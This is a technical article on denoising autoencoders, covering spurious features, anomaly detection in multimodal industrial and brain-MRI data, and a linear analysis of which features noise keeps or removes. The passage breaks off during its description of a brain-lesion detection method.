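# Noise-injected autoencoders for removing spurious features and detecting anomalies in multimodal data

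## What noise-injected autoencoders do and what counts as a spurious feature

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its own input. Its encoder turns the input, such as a photograph of a machine part, into a list of numbers called the internal representation, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a photograph. A denoising autoencoder, or noise-injected autoencoder, is trained to rebuild the original input from a deliberately damaged copy. The name covers a family of methods, since the damage can take many forms and can enter the network in several places.

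Some researchers use noise-injected autoencoders to represent data without misleading features, such as the background of a photograph. Others use them to detect anomalies, such as a defective part or a lesion in a brain scan. The data are often multimodal, meaning that each case has several kinds of input (modalities), such as a colour image and a depth map of the same object. The two aims overlap, but a network can get better at finding anomalies while its output still depends on the background.

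### The denoising objective

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, write the encoder as a function $f$ and the decoder as a function $g$. An input $x$ gives the representation $h = f(x)$, and the representation gives the reconstruction $r = g(h)$. A loss function measures how far $r$ lies from $x$. For real-valued data the natural choice is the squared error, which adds up the squared differences over all pixels or readings. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to make the total as small as possible over the training examples $x^{(t)}$:

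$$J_{AE} = \sum_t \lVert x^{(t)} - g(f(x^{(t)})) \rVert^2$$

If the representation holds at least as many numbers as the input, the network can reach zero error on this objective by copying the input, without extracting anything useful. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, a representation smaller than the input. With a linear encoder and decoder, a bottleneck network finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method of keeping the directions in which data vary most.

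Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, changed the task instead of the size of the representation. For each training example they draw a corrupted copy $\tilde{x}$ from a chosen random process $q(\tilde{x} \mid x)$, run the copy through encoder and decoder, and compare the result with the clean $x$. With squared error the objective becomes

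$$J_{DAE} = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{q(\tilde{x} \mid x^{(t)})} \lVert x^{(t)} - g(f(\tilde{x})) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over corruptions. In practice the training program draws one or a few new corrupted copies whenever an example comes up. The corruption belongs to training only, and the finished encoder receives intact inputs.

If the corruption adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ components, a network that copies its input has an average error of $d\sigma^2$, because it reproduces all the noise. To reduce this error, the network must use regularities among the components. In Vincent and colleagues' geometric interpretation, natural data concentrate near a low-dimensional surface, corruption pushes points off it, and the network learns to map them back.

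The loss uses no labels or list of unwanted features. It covers the whole of $x$, including the background, and a blotted-out piece of background is often easy to restore from the pixels around it. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), Vincent and colleagues point out that denoising training still maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the clean input and the representation, which measures how much information the representation carries about the input. So there is no general reason to expect denoising to discard a background. What it discards depends on the corruption and on the statistics of the data, and for linear networks a formula gives the exact answer.

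### Kinds and places of corruption

The 2010 paper uses three simple corruptions. Gaussian noise adds a small random number to every component. Masking noise sets a randomly chosen fraction $\nu$ of the components to zero. Salt-and-pepper noise sets the chosen fraction to the minimum or maximum value by a coin flip. Masking completely removes the values it hits, so the network can recover them only through dependencies between components. Vincent and colleagues therefore doubt that masking makes much sense for data with very few dimensions. They also describe a variant that weights the error on corrupted components more heavily than the error on the rest, up to the extreme where only the corrupted components count.

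Corruption can also have structure. In industrial inspection, engineers paste synthetic defects onto images of defect-free products and train the network to restore the originals. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) lists this technique, along with masking, among the standard remedies for copying. Vincent and colleagues had already called the corruption process an obvious place to put prior knowledge, but they left such knowledge out so that their method would work on any kind of data. Unlike Gaussian noise, a pasted pattern can carry information about which features are spurious.

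The input is the most obvious place to add corruption, but not the only one. The 2008 paper also corrupts intermediate representations, by training each layer of a deep network to denoise the output of the layer below. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022), which introduced the inspection system UniAD, adds noise to image features ("feature jittering") and trains the network to recover the clean ones. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) combines noisy bottlenecks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen internal units during training. The corruption can also blank a whole modality, so that the network has to rebuild a depth map, for example, from the colour image alone. It can then recover only what the two modalities share. Vincent and colleagues made a similar point in 2008 when they cited people's ability to recall a concept formed from image and sound after one of the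 two has gone missing.

Geras and Sutton (2014), in *Scheduled Denoising Autoencoders*, found that heavy corruption leads to coarse features and light corruption to fine ones. If only a few pixels are missing, the network can restore them from their neighbours, but if most are missing it has to use distant regions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the best single masking level was 40% for a network with 1,000 hidden units and 10% for one with 5,000. Gradually lowering the noise during training worked better than any single level. With 5,000 units, it reduced the error rate of a classifier built on the features from 38.64% to 36.77%. Heavy noise may well preserve the wrong features, since an irrelevant background is coarse and a hairline crack is fine.

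### Early history

The idea is much older than its present uses. In 1987 LeCun, and separately Gallinari and colleagues, trained networks to restore binary patterns in which a random fraction of the bits had flipped. They wanted an associative memory as an alternative to Hopfield networks, and LeCun studied how many patterns such a network could recall. In 1998 Seung trained a recurrent network to complete images with a square patch blanked at a random position, an early case of structured masking. Vincent and colleagues later used denoising to prepare deep networks for classification, one layer at a time, and judged the result by the classifier's accuracy. Their stated aim was to learn good general features, which did not include removing spurious correlations or detecting anomalies.

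### Spurious features and useful signal

Suppose a factory photographs metal brackets. Most of the scratched brackets happen to come from a production line with a green conveyor belt, and most of the undamaged ones from a line with a grey belt. A classifier trained on these photographs can do well by relying on belt colour, but it fails once the factory repaints the belts. Belt colour is a spurious feature because it correlates with the target in the training data but not reliably in use. The scratch is the useful signal, the information that the task needs and that remains reliable when conditions change.

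Formal definitions can differ on whether the belt colour counts as spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. By this definition, the belt colour would not be spurious if every scratch were plainly visible, because the scratch alone would determine the label and the belt would add no information. A network might still rely on the belt, though, because it is easier to detect. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a definition that fits the factory example better. For a given label, the core features have the same distribution in training and testing, and the spurious features do not. Scratched brackets look scratched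 in both, but they mostly lie on green belts only in training.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that in photographs of water birds and land birds, the scenery is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to classify it by habitat. Therefore, no statistic computed from the training data alone can separate spurious features from relevant ones. For example, *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that several of the features most strongly associated with the label were mostly spurious. Someone has to specify which features are misleading, and random noise does not supply that knowledge.

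### Two faults called "shortcut"

The literature uses "shortcut" for two different faults. A *shortcut correlation* is a link that a model exploits, such as the one between belt colour and scratches. In a *copying shortcut*, which occurs only in networks that reconstruct their input, the network passes the input straight through, defects included. Papers on anomaly detection call this the "identical shortcut" or "identity shortcut". The UniAD paper reports that as training went on, the reconstruction loss kept falling while anomaly detection got worse. One picture in *Unified Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Matching Cost Filtering* (2025) shows a small hole in a hazelnut that is still there in the reconstruction, so the difference between input and reconstruction hardly reveals it.

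Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *BoRAD*, set the two faults side by side with the help of the information bottleneck, a training objective that keeps what a representation $Z$ says about a chosen label $Y$ and discards the rest of the input $X$:

$$\min \; I(X;Z) - \beta \, I(Z;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets the penalty for losing information about the label. Compression of this kind does not by itself remove a shortcut correlation. If belt colour predicts the training labels well and takes few numbers to encode, keeping it may be the most compact way to preserve information about the label. A copying network has the opposite problem, since its representation retains nearly everything in the input.

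A remedy for copying may therefore do nothing about the belt, and could make the problem worse by tying the network more closely to the backgrounds in its training data. UniAD and *ShortcutBreaker* use noise to prevent copying, though *ShortcutBreaker* states that adding noise to features is often of limited use for this in complex scenes. In anomaly detection papers, the claim that noise reduces "shortcut learning" usually refers to copying.

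### Detecting anomalies from normal data

Defects are rare and varied, so collecting a large labelled set of them is impractical. As *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains, engineers commonly train a reconstruction network on normal examples only, hoping it will rebuild normal patterns well and abnormal ones badly. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite ways this can fail. The network may rebuild anomalies too accurately, or it may lose legitimate variation among normal examples. In the paper's study with handwritten digits, where 4, 5 and 7 count as normal, a 1 can fall within the range of shapes the network has learned from those three. The network then reproduces the 1 almost unchanged, and it escapes detection.

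A model trained only on normal data can still learn spurious features. If every defect-free bracket in the training set lies on a grey belt, the model may flag a defect-free bracket on a green belt as anomalous.

There are two main ways to use an autoencoder as an anomaly detector. The first is to compute a residual score, which measures the difference between the input and its reconstruction. *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024), for example, computes the distance between the two at every location to map suspicious areas, then smooths the map and takes its maximum as the score for the whole image. The second is to compute a latent score from the internal representation instead of the reconstruction. In *Convolutional autoencoder-based multimodal one-class classification*, Laakom, Sohrab and colleagues (2023) trained a pair of autoencoders on two views of each aquatic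 invertebrate, pulling the joint representation of normal specimens towards zero. At test time they discarded the decoders and used the representation's distance from zero as the score.

Noise can move the two scores in opposite directions. If it causes the network to erase a defect from the reconstruction, the residual grows. But the same erasure may also remove the defect from the representation, making it harder to detect with a latent score. Yamaç and colleagues likewise predict that normal and anomalous cases can become harder to tell apart in a representation as it becomes more compact.

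Three measures of detection recur, none of which requires a choice of threshold.

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so that 0.5 is chance.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly anomalous) against recall (the share of anomalies that the detector flags).
- AUPRO averages how much of each separate defective region the detector covers, over a range of false-positive rates, so that a small defect counts as much as a large one.

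Laakom and colleagues' average AUROC was 0.578, against 0.511 and 0.49 for the single views, an improvement but still close to chance. The choice of metric makes a large difference. On MVTec AD, a standard set of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product, Hoang and colleagues list UniAD at 96.8% AUROC for individual pixels, 90.7% AUPRO and only 43.4% average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC. Defective pixels are so rare that even a small share of false alarms among the normal ones lowers precision sharply. In the same comparison, DeSTSeg has a higher average precision (54.3%) but a far lower AUPRO (64.8%).

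### The removal test

A claim that noise removed a spurious feature has to survive four questions, which together make up the removal test:

1. Did the researchers know what the spurious feature was?
2. Did that feature become harder to recover from the representation, or lose influence on the output?
3. Did the useful signal survive?
4. Did the experiment isolate the effect of the noise from everything else that changed?

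To test whether the belt colour is recoverable, one can train a small classifier to predict it from the representation. To test whether the colour influences the model's predictions, one can easily adapt a procedure from *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers. *UNMASK* takes examples in which a cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and measures how often the model still predicts the label that usually goes with the cue. It then compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent. In the factory, this means checking whether sound brackets trigger false alarms more often on green belts than on grey ones. To isolate the effect of the noise, one needs to train the same network on the same data and schedule, once with the corruption and once without.

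Better detection accuracy does not show that a detector ignores spurious features. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined a simple detector that scores an image by its distance from normal training images. It is not an autoencoder, but the lesson applies to autoencoders too. The detector reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.92 on five MVTec AD categories, but an analysis showed that its decisions depended partly on fine-grained detail in irrelevant background pixels. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method that smooths away such detail, F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved. An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found that every detector it studied relied on the wrong features in at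 least some cases.

An autoencoder with added noise may become more accurate because it has stopped copying defects, or because its output now depends more heavily on the belt. Both changes raise accuracy on a test set where scratches and green belts still occur together. A network that retained no information about the belt might well score lower on that test set than before.

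## The linear case: which features noise keeps and which it removes

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and decoder each multiply their input by a matrix, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix. Practical networks are more complicated, but for a linear one we can calculate exactly how noise affects each feature of the data. When the noise is equal everywhere, its effect on a feature depends on how much the feature varies, not on whether it is spurious.

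### The shrinkage formula

Take a single feature, such as the brightness of a photograph's background, and measure it as a deviation $x$ from its average. Across the training examples it has variance $v$. The corruption adds independent noise $n$ of variance $s$, and the network multiplies the noisy value by a number $w$ to estimate the clean one. Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - w(x+n))^2\right] = (1-w)^2 v + w^2 s$$

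The first term is the cost of shrinking real variation, and the second is the cost of letting noise through. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best compromise:

$$w^* = \frac{v}{v+s}$$

Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, reached the same formula by tracking how such a network's weights change during training. In their simulations with $v = 1$, the multiplier settled at 1 without noise, 1/2 with noise of variance 1, and 1/6 with noise of variance 5.

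An image has thousands of pixels that vary together, so the formula applies to directions rather than to single pixels. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the pixels, such as the whole background getting lighter. Principal component analysis finds directions that are uncorrelated with one another. If every pixel receives independent noise of variance $s$, the noise also has variance $s$ along each of these directions. The error then splits into one term per direction, and the network shrinks each direction by the factor $v/(v+s)$, where $v$ is the data's variance along that direction.

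Suppose the noise has variance 1, a spurious background has variance 9, and a useful feature has variance 0.25. The network keeps 90% of the background, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, but only 20% of the useful feature, since 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. Pretorius and colleagues present suppressing low-variance directions as a benefit, because these directions often carry little signal and lead to overfitting. That is a reasonable default for many datasets, but it can also suppress useful features such as a hairline scratch, which changes only a few pixels by a small amount.

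When Pretorius and colleagues trained linear networks on real images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the measured shrinkage closely followed the formula's predictions. Networks with a standard nonlinearity behaved similarly, though each of those results comes from a single training run. The same paper shows that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produces an identical multiplier if its strength is $vs/(v+s)$. In the example, this strength would be 0.9 for the background and 0.2 for the useful feature, so noise acts like weight decay with a separate strength for each direction. An experiment that credits noise with an effect should ideally include a network with weight decay for comparison.

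If the input is intact, a classifier that reads the network's output can recover a feature that the network has shrunk. It can multiply the useful feature by 5 to restore it in full. It can also restore a background shrunk to a hundredth of its size, although a penalty on large weights in the classifier would make that background harder to use. By the second question of the removal test, then, shrinking a feature does not remove it, and a linear network needs a bottleneck to discard one.

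### What remains in the residual

The residual holds whatever the reconstruction lacks. For an intact input $x$ it is

$$x - w^*x = \frac{s}{v+s}\,x$$

In the example, a background shift of 3, which is one standard deviation, leaves 0.3 in the residual. A defect that shows up as a reading of 1 on the useful feature leaves 0.8. The background shift is three times as large as the defect in the photograph, but in the residual the defect is more than twice as large as the shift. This happens because training with noise makes the network leave most of the defect out of the reconstruction. Without noise, a network with no bottleneck would copy both the shift and the defect and leave a residual of zero.

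Adding noise helps only up to a point. With a noise variance of 100, the background shift leaves a residual of 2.75 and the defect leaves 1.00, so the full residual is little more than a copy of the photograph. With a variance of 0.01, the defect's residual is over eleven times the background's, but at 0.04 and 0.003 both are small enough that minor training errors could obscure them.

The background stays out of the residual only because it varied a lot in training. If the training photographs show only grey belts, belt colour has near-zero variance, the factor $s/(v+s)$ is close to 1, and almost all of a green belt's difference from grey ends up in the residual. Adding noise does not help here, but adding training photographs of normal brackets on belts of many colours would.

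### Two modalities

Suppose a colour camera and a depth sensor each supply one reading, and a single factor of variance 1 sets both. Along the direction in which the two readings rise and fall together, the factor has variance 2, since each modality contributes 1, while independent noise of variance 1 on each reading still has variance 1. The network therefore keeps 2/3 of the shared factor, but only 1/2 of a private factor of variance 1, which appears in just one modality. It keeps more of the shared factor because it can average away some of the noise across the two readings. With four modalities, such as four MRI sequences of one brain, it would keep 4/5 of the shared factor.

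Disagreement between the modalities has no variance in these training data, so the network removes it. A colour reading of 1 and a depth reading of 0 consist of a shared value of 0.5 plus a disagreement of +0.5 in colour and −0.5 in depth. The network shrinks the shared value to 1/3 and drops the disagreement, so it reconstructs both readings as 1/3 and leaves residuals of 2/3 in colour and −1/3 in depth. These residuals are useful for detecting faults that make the modalities stop matching.

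Favouring shared features is unhelpful when the spurious feature appears in both modalities. A green belt that sits slightly higher than the grey one changes both the colour image and the depth map, whereas a shallow scratch may change only the colour image. Given equal variance within each modality, the network keeps 2/3 of the belt and 1/2 of the scratch. Agreement between sensors is evidence that a feature is real, but a real feature such as the belt can still be spurious. Blanking a whole modality during training favours shared features even more strongly.

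### Why equal noise cannot change the ranking

With a bottleneck, the network has to choose which directions to keep. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, solved this problem for a linear denoising autoencoder. Write $X$ for the matrix of clean inputs, with one input per column, and $X'$ for the corrupted version. Their theorem states that the best encoder with $K$ numbers spans the top $K$ solutions $u$ of

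$$\max_u \; \frac{u^\top \, \mathbb{E}[X'] \, X^\top X \, \mathbb{E}[X']^\top u}{u^\top \, \mathbb{E}[X'X'^\top] \, u}$$

where the averages run over the corruption. Equal Gaussian noise leaves the average input unchanged and adds $s$ to the variance in every direction. For a principal direction of variance $v$, and up to a factor for the number of examples, the ratio then becomes

$$\frac{v^2}{v+s}$$

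The same score follows from the shrinkage formula. If the network does not encode the direction, its error there is $v$. If it uses one of its $K$ numbers to encode the direction, the error falls to $vs/(v+s)$, a reduction of $v^2/(v+s)$.

This score rises with $v$ at every noise level, so noise never changes the order of the directions. Without noise, the background scores 9 and the useful feature 0.25. At a noise variance of 1 the scores are 8.1 and 0.05, and at 100 they are 0.74 and 0.0006. A network that can store only one number therefore stores the background in all three cases. This is fine for a residual detector, because the whole defect stays in the residual, but it is bad for anyone who wants to use the representation, which then omits the useful feature.

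Balestriero and LeCun then train a linear classifier on the representations of clean inputs. Since the noise only rescales each retained direction, the classifier can compensate by adjusting its weights. By their Corollary 3.1, the encoder and classifier combined are therefore the same at every noise level, for any supervised task, so equal Gaussian noise can neither improve nor harm the classifier.

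The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, listing additive Gaussian noise among the strategies that are not beneficial. The proof covers only linear networks, squared error and noise of equal variance in all directions, so it does not rule out a benefit from Gaussian noise with a different variance in each direction.

### High-variance features in real images

The example above assumes that the misleading feature varies more than the useful one. Balestriero and LeCun tested how far real images are like this. They used principal component analysis to project TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, onto selected directions, and trained a classifier on the projected images. With the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, it reached 45% test accuracy. With the bottom directions, which account for only 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the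 percentages add up to more than 100.)

Image backgrounds worsen the mismatch between reconstruction and classification. For datasets of images without backgrounds, a representation a fifth the size of the input was enough for both tasks. For TinyImageNet, agreement between the tasks grew in proportion to the size of the representation and was complete only when the representation was as large as the input. Training adds to the problem because autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly.

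Reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has learned useful features. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, and gave one of each pair an added classification signal. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The useful features account for so little of the pixel variance that learning them barely changes the error.

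Other work finds the same pattern outside pixel space. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) examined the internal features of three large pretrained image encoders, DINOv2, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, in a maze navigation task. In all three, the first principal component accounted for much of the variance and correlated with backgrounds and distractors, though the paper notes that this may not hold for every encoder or environment. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) trained a nonlinear autoencoder on small photographs and found the largest errors in fine detail, at high spatial frequencies. But if many tasks are as redundant as this title claims, a network can lose some directions and still solve them. The 45% accuracy on TinyImageNet's top directions is far above chance and fits that view, so "uninformative" in Balestriero and LeCun's title is too strong a word for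 those directions.

Like detection accuracy, these figures do not measure whether a shortcut correlation has been removed, because a belt colour that predicts the labels in both training and test photographs would count as informative.

### Why masking can change it

The corollary does not apply to masking because masking does not disturb all directions equally. *Rapid Feature Learning with Stacked Linear Denoisers* (2011) derived the best linear denoiser for random masking, averaged over infinitely many corrupted copies. If each pixel is kept with probability $q$ and pixel values are measured from their average, masking has the same effect, apart from an overall rescaling, as adding independent noise to each pixel with variance $(1-q)/q$ times that pixel's own variance. If all pixels have the same variance, this noise is equal in all directions and the ranking does not change.

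Suppose a lamp reflection affects a single pixel with variance 9, while a useful pattern moves 16 other pixels together, each with variance 0.5. The pattern has variance 16 × 0.5 = 8 along its own direction, so without noise the reflection ranks first. Masking half the pixels acts like noise of variance 9 on the reflection and 0.5 on the pattern. The scores become 81/18 = 4.5 for the reflection and 64/8.5 = 7.5 for the pattern. The order reverses because the network can restore hidden parts of the pattern from its visible pixels, while the reflection appears in no other pixel from which it could be restored.

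Whether this helps depends on which of the two features is spurious. If a wide background changes the 16 pixels and a tiny defect changes the single one, the same masking promotes the background over the defect. Balestriero and LeCun also found that masking helps in some cases and harms in others. They calculated the effect of hiding between 0% and 99% of an image in patches of 1×1, 2×2 or 4×4 pixels. On CIFAR-100, where reconstruction and classification had agreed poorly, masking improved the agreement. On ArabicDigits, where they already agreed well, every patch size except 1×1 did harm. The gains also shrank as the representation grew.

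For deep networks, Balestriero and LeCun cite the masked autoencoder, which rebuilds images from which most patches are missing. Its accuracy on ImageNet rises from about 50% to 74% when training includes masking. This gain is large, but it is in general accuracy and is not tied to any particular spurious feature. Balestriero and LeCun add that one can work out in advance whether a type of noise will affect later tasks, but one must know the task to tell whether the effect will be good or bad.

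### Noise aimed at a known background

Gaussian noise can reverse the ranking too if it is much stronger in some directions than in others. In the earlier example, the background has variance 9 and the useful feature has variance 0.25. If we add noise of variance 900 along the background direction and 0.01 along the useful one, the background's score falls to 81/909 = 0.09, while the useful feature scores 0.0625/0.26 = 0.24. A network that can store only one number now stores the useful feature.

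This noise harms a residual detector as much as it helps the representation. The table compares several choices of noise for a network without a bottleneck.

| Noise variance | Share of background kept | Share of useful feature kept | Residual of a background shift of 3 | Residual of a defect of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 900 / 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 2.97 | 0.04 |
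| 0.01 / 9 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.97 |

Noise that removes the background from the representation leaves nearly all of the background in the residual, where it obscures the defect. A detector that uses the residual instead needs strong noise along the direction of the defect and little on the background. Pasting synthetic defects onto normal images is roughly a version of the last row. In both cases, someone has to know the direction in advance.

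Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out how strong the aim must be. Balestriero is one of the authors, and the paper extends the earlier analysis to noise with any covariance. It divides the data into useful and irrelevant directions and adds two kinds of noise in training. One is general noise. The other is an imitation of the irrelevant variation, magnified by a factor $\alpha$. Let $v_b$ and $v_u$ be the variances of one irrelevant and one useful feature, and let $s_b$ and $s_u$ be the variances of the general noise on each. With unlimited data, the encoder drops the irrelevant feature if and only if

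$$\alpha^2 > \frac{v_b}{\eta^2} - \frac{s_b}{v_b} - 1, \qquad \eta^2 = \frac{v_u^2}{v_u + s_u}$$

In the running example, with general noise of 0.01 on both features, $\alpha$ must exceed about 6, meaning the artificial background variation needs a standard deviation more than about six times that of the natural variation. Mild variation of the background during training would leave the ranking unchanged, even if it were in exactly the right direction.

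More data cannot make up for badly aimed noise. Van Assel and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where a model given enough labelled data learns to ignore the irrelevant variation however the noise is aimed. The contrast assumes that the irrelevant variation is independent of the label. A shortcut such as belt colour breaks this assumption because it is correlated with the label in training, so more photographs of scratched brackets on green belts would not teach a supervised classifier to ignore the belt.

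The paper's main comparison is with joint-embedding methods, which train an encoder to give similar representations to two corrupted copies of the same input, without reconstructing the input. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) also favors these methods when the useful features have little effect on reconstruction. In the linear case with additive noise, joint-embedding methods rank a direction by $v/(v+s)$, while reconstruction ranks it by $v^2/(v+s)$, so a large variance counts for less in joint embedding. In the running example, $\alpha$ then has to exceed only about 0.2. When the irrelevant feature varies less than the useful one, reconstruction becomes the less demanding method. Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge that the irrelevant components are typically unknown in practice, so they want the requirement to be as weak as possible.

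Their experiments with linear models on MNIST plus artificial noise matched the theory. They also tested deep networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, after degrading the images with pixelation, Gaussian noise or zoom blur at increasing severity. From the mildest to the most severe level, the masked autoencoder lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy, while two joint-embedding systems, DINO and BYOL, lost 10.5% and 12.4%. These figures fit the theory, but the gap may have other causes because the systems differ in more than whether they reconstruct. BYOL, for example, used a different network architecture from the other two. The closest test of aimed noise used photographs to which the researchers had added artificial fog, so they knew which feature was irrelevant. Adding light fog during training helped a joint-embedding network separate the classes.

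### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Nonlinear networks have no comparable formula, but there is an approximation for weak noise. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) showed that training on noisy inputs amounts to adding a penalty to the error function. He reduced this penalty to one that contains only first derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard technique for favouring smooth solutions.

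Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, applied the idea to denoising autoencoders. Write $r(x)$ for the reconstruction of $x$. The matrix of its sensitivities, which records how much each output value changes when each input value changes slightly, is the Jacobian $\partial r/\partial x$. For Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, the denoising loss is approximately

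$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x} \right\rVert_F^2\right]$$

where the second term adds up the squares of all the sensitivities. For a single feature in a linear network the Jacobian is just $w$, and the expression becomes $(1-w)^2v + \sigma^2w^2$, the error from which the shrinkage formula came. In that case it is exact at any noise level.

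The penalty weights sensitivity equally in every direction, so the network stays sensitive where this reduces the reconstruction error most, which is in the directions where the data vary most. The penalty applies to the encoder and decoder together. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) contrasts this with the contractive autoencoder, which penalises only the encoder's sensitivity. A denoising network's output can therefore be insensitive to the background while its representation still responds strongly to it. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) recovers the contractive penalty by injecting suitable noise at the hidden units instead of the input.

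Alain and Bengio also showed what the residual measures when the noise is weak and the network has enough capacity and data:

$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2 \, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $p$ is the probability density of the training data. The network's correction, or residual, points towards more common inputs, and its size reflects how steeply the log-density rises. Alain and Bengio stress that this contradicts the older interpretation of reconstruction error as a direct measure of how improbable an input is. An odd input gets a small residual where the density is flat. This could happen at the centre of a small cluster of faulty parts that slipped into the training set, or midway between two kinds of normal part.

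These results may not hold for the heavy corruption that many practical systems use. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) derives the penalty from a second-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate only for small disturbances, and blanking half an image is a large one. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) calls attempts to express dropout as a penalty on the original loss ill-founded. The masking calculation above avoids the problem because it needs no expansion for a linear network with squared error.

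### What the linear case leaves out

A linear network shrinks a given direction by the same factor for every input. Alain and Bengio point out that a nonlinear network can preserve different directions at different inputs. For example, it might keep fine texture on the metal bracket and discard it on the belt. A single matrix acting on a flattened photograph can't do this if the bracket moves around the frame. The linear results therefore don't prove that equal noise is useless in a deep network, but they do rule out one common reason for expecting it to work, which is that noise inherently removes whatever is irrelevant.

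The formulas also assume that the variances are known exactly and that training averages over all possible corruptions. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (2025) solves the linear problem for a limited set of examples with one fixed corrupted copy of each. When there are fewer examples than pixels, the solution depends on the particular noise added to the examples. Noise with spatial structure, such as smooth blotches, requires a full covariance matrix in place of the single number $s$, and can affect coarse and fine features differently.

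The worked examples treat the background and the useful feature as uncorrelated, which is their most serious omission for removing spurious features. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, and the noise is again aimed at the background, with variance 900 there and 0.01 on the useful feature. The best linear denoiser now almost ignores the background in its input. But when the useful feature is 1 and the background is exactly average, it outputs a background shift of about 4.6. The denoiser predicts the background from the useful feature, so the residual is large in a part of the image where nothing is wrong.

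This happens because the loss compares the output with the clean input, which still contains the spurious feature however strong the corruption. *CrossJEPA* (2025), which trains 3D representations from 2D images, argues more generally that lowering the reconstruction error forces the representation to encode whatever is predictable in the target, even if it is irrelevant to the task. To stop the network from filling in the green belt, one would have to remove the belt from the target or exclude it from the loss.

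## Brain scans: why the shape of the noise matters

According to the linear analysis, a residual detector needs strong noise along the direction of the defect and little noise elsewhere. Brain lesions vary too much in position, outline and brightness for anyone to specify that direction in advance. But they usually cover many neighbouring pixels, and noise can be made to do so too. In *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023), Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues trained the same network to remove either soft blotches of noise or ordinary pixel-by-pixel noise. Training with the blotches produced a far better tumour detector.

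### Making and removing coarse noise

An MRI scanner can image the same slice of the brain with several settings, called sequences, each of which brings out different tissue. Kascenas and colleagues used four: T1, T1 after the injection of a contrast agent, T2, and FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from fluid and makes many lesions stand out as bright areas. They stacked the four aligned images as channels of a single input, much as a colour photograph stacks red, green and blue. The training procedure has five steps:

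1. Draw a 16 × 16 grid of Gaussian random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where nearly all brain tissue lies between 0 and 1.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the slice, 128 × 128 pixels, filling in smoothly between the grid points. The numbers turn into soft light and dark blotches.
3. Shift the pattern by a random distance, so that the blotches do not always peak at the same pixels.
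4. Make a separate pattern for each of the four sequences and add it to that sequence's image.
5. Train the network to output the four clean images.

At test time, the autoencoder takes the scan without added noise. Each pixel's anomaly score is its absolute residual, averaged over the four sequences. A median filter then removes isolated specks from the anomaly map.

The network is a U-Net, an encoder and decoder with skip connections that carry fine detail directly between them. Without noise, it could copy its input, lesions included, so noise replaces the bottleneck that other designs use to prevent this. Kascenas, Pugeault and O'Neil had introduced the method in *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022). They objected that bottlenecks also degrade the reconstruction of healthy tissue, which then appears in the residual as false positives. Their claim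 in that paper covered only hyperintense lesions, which are brighter than the tissue around them.

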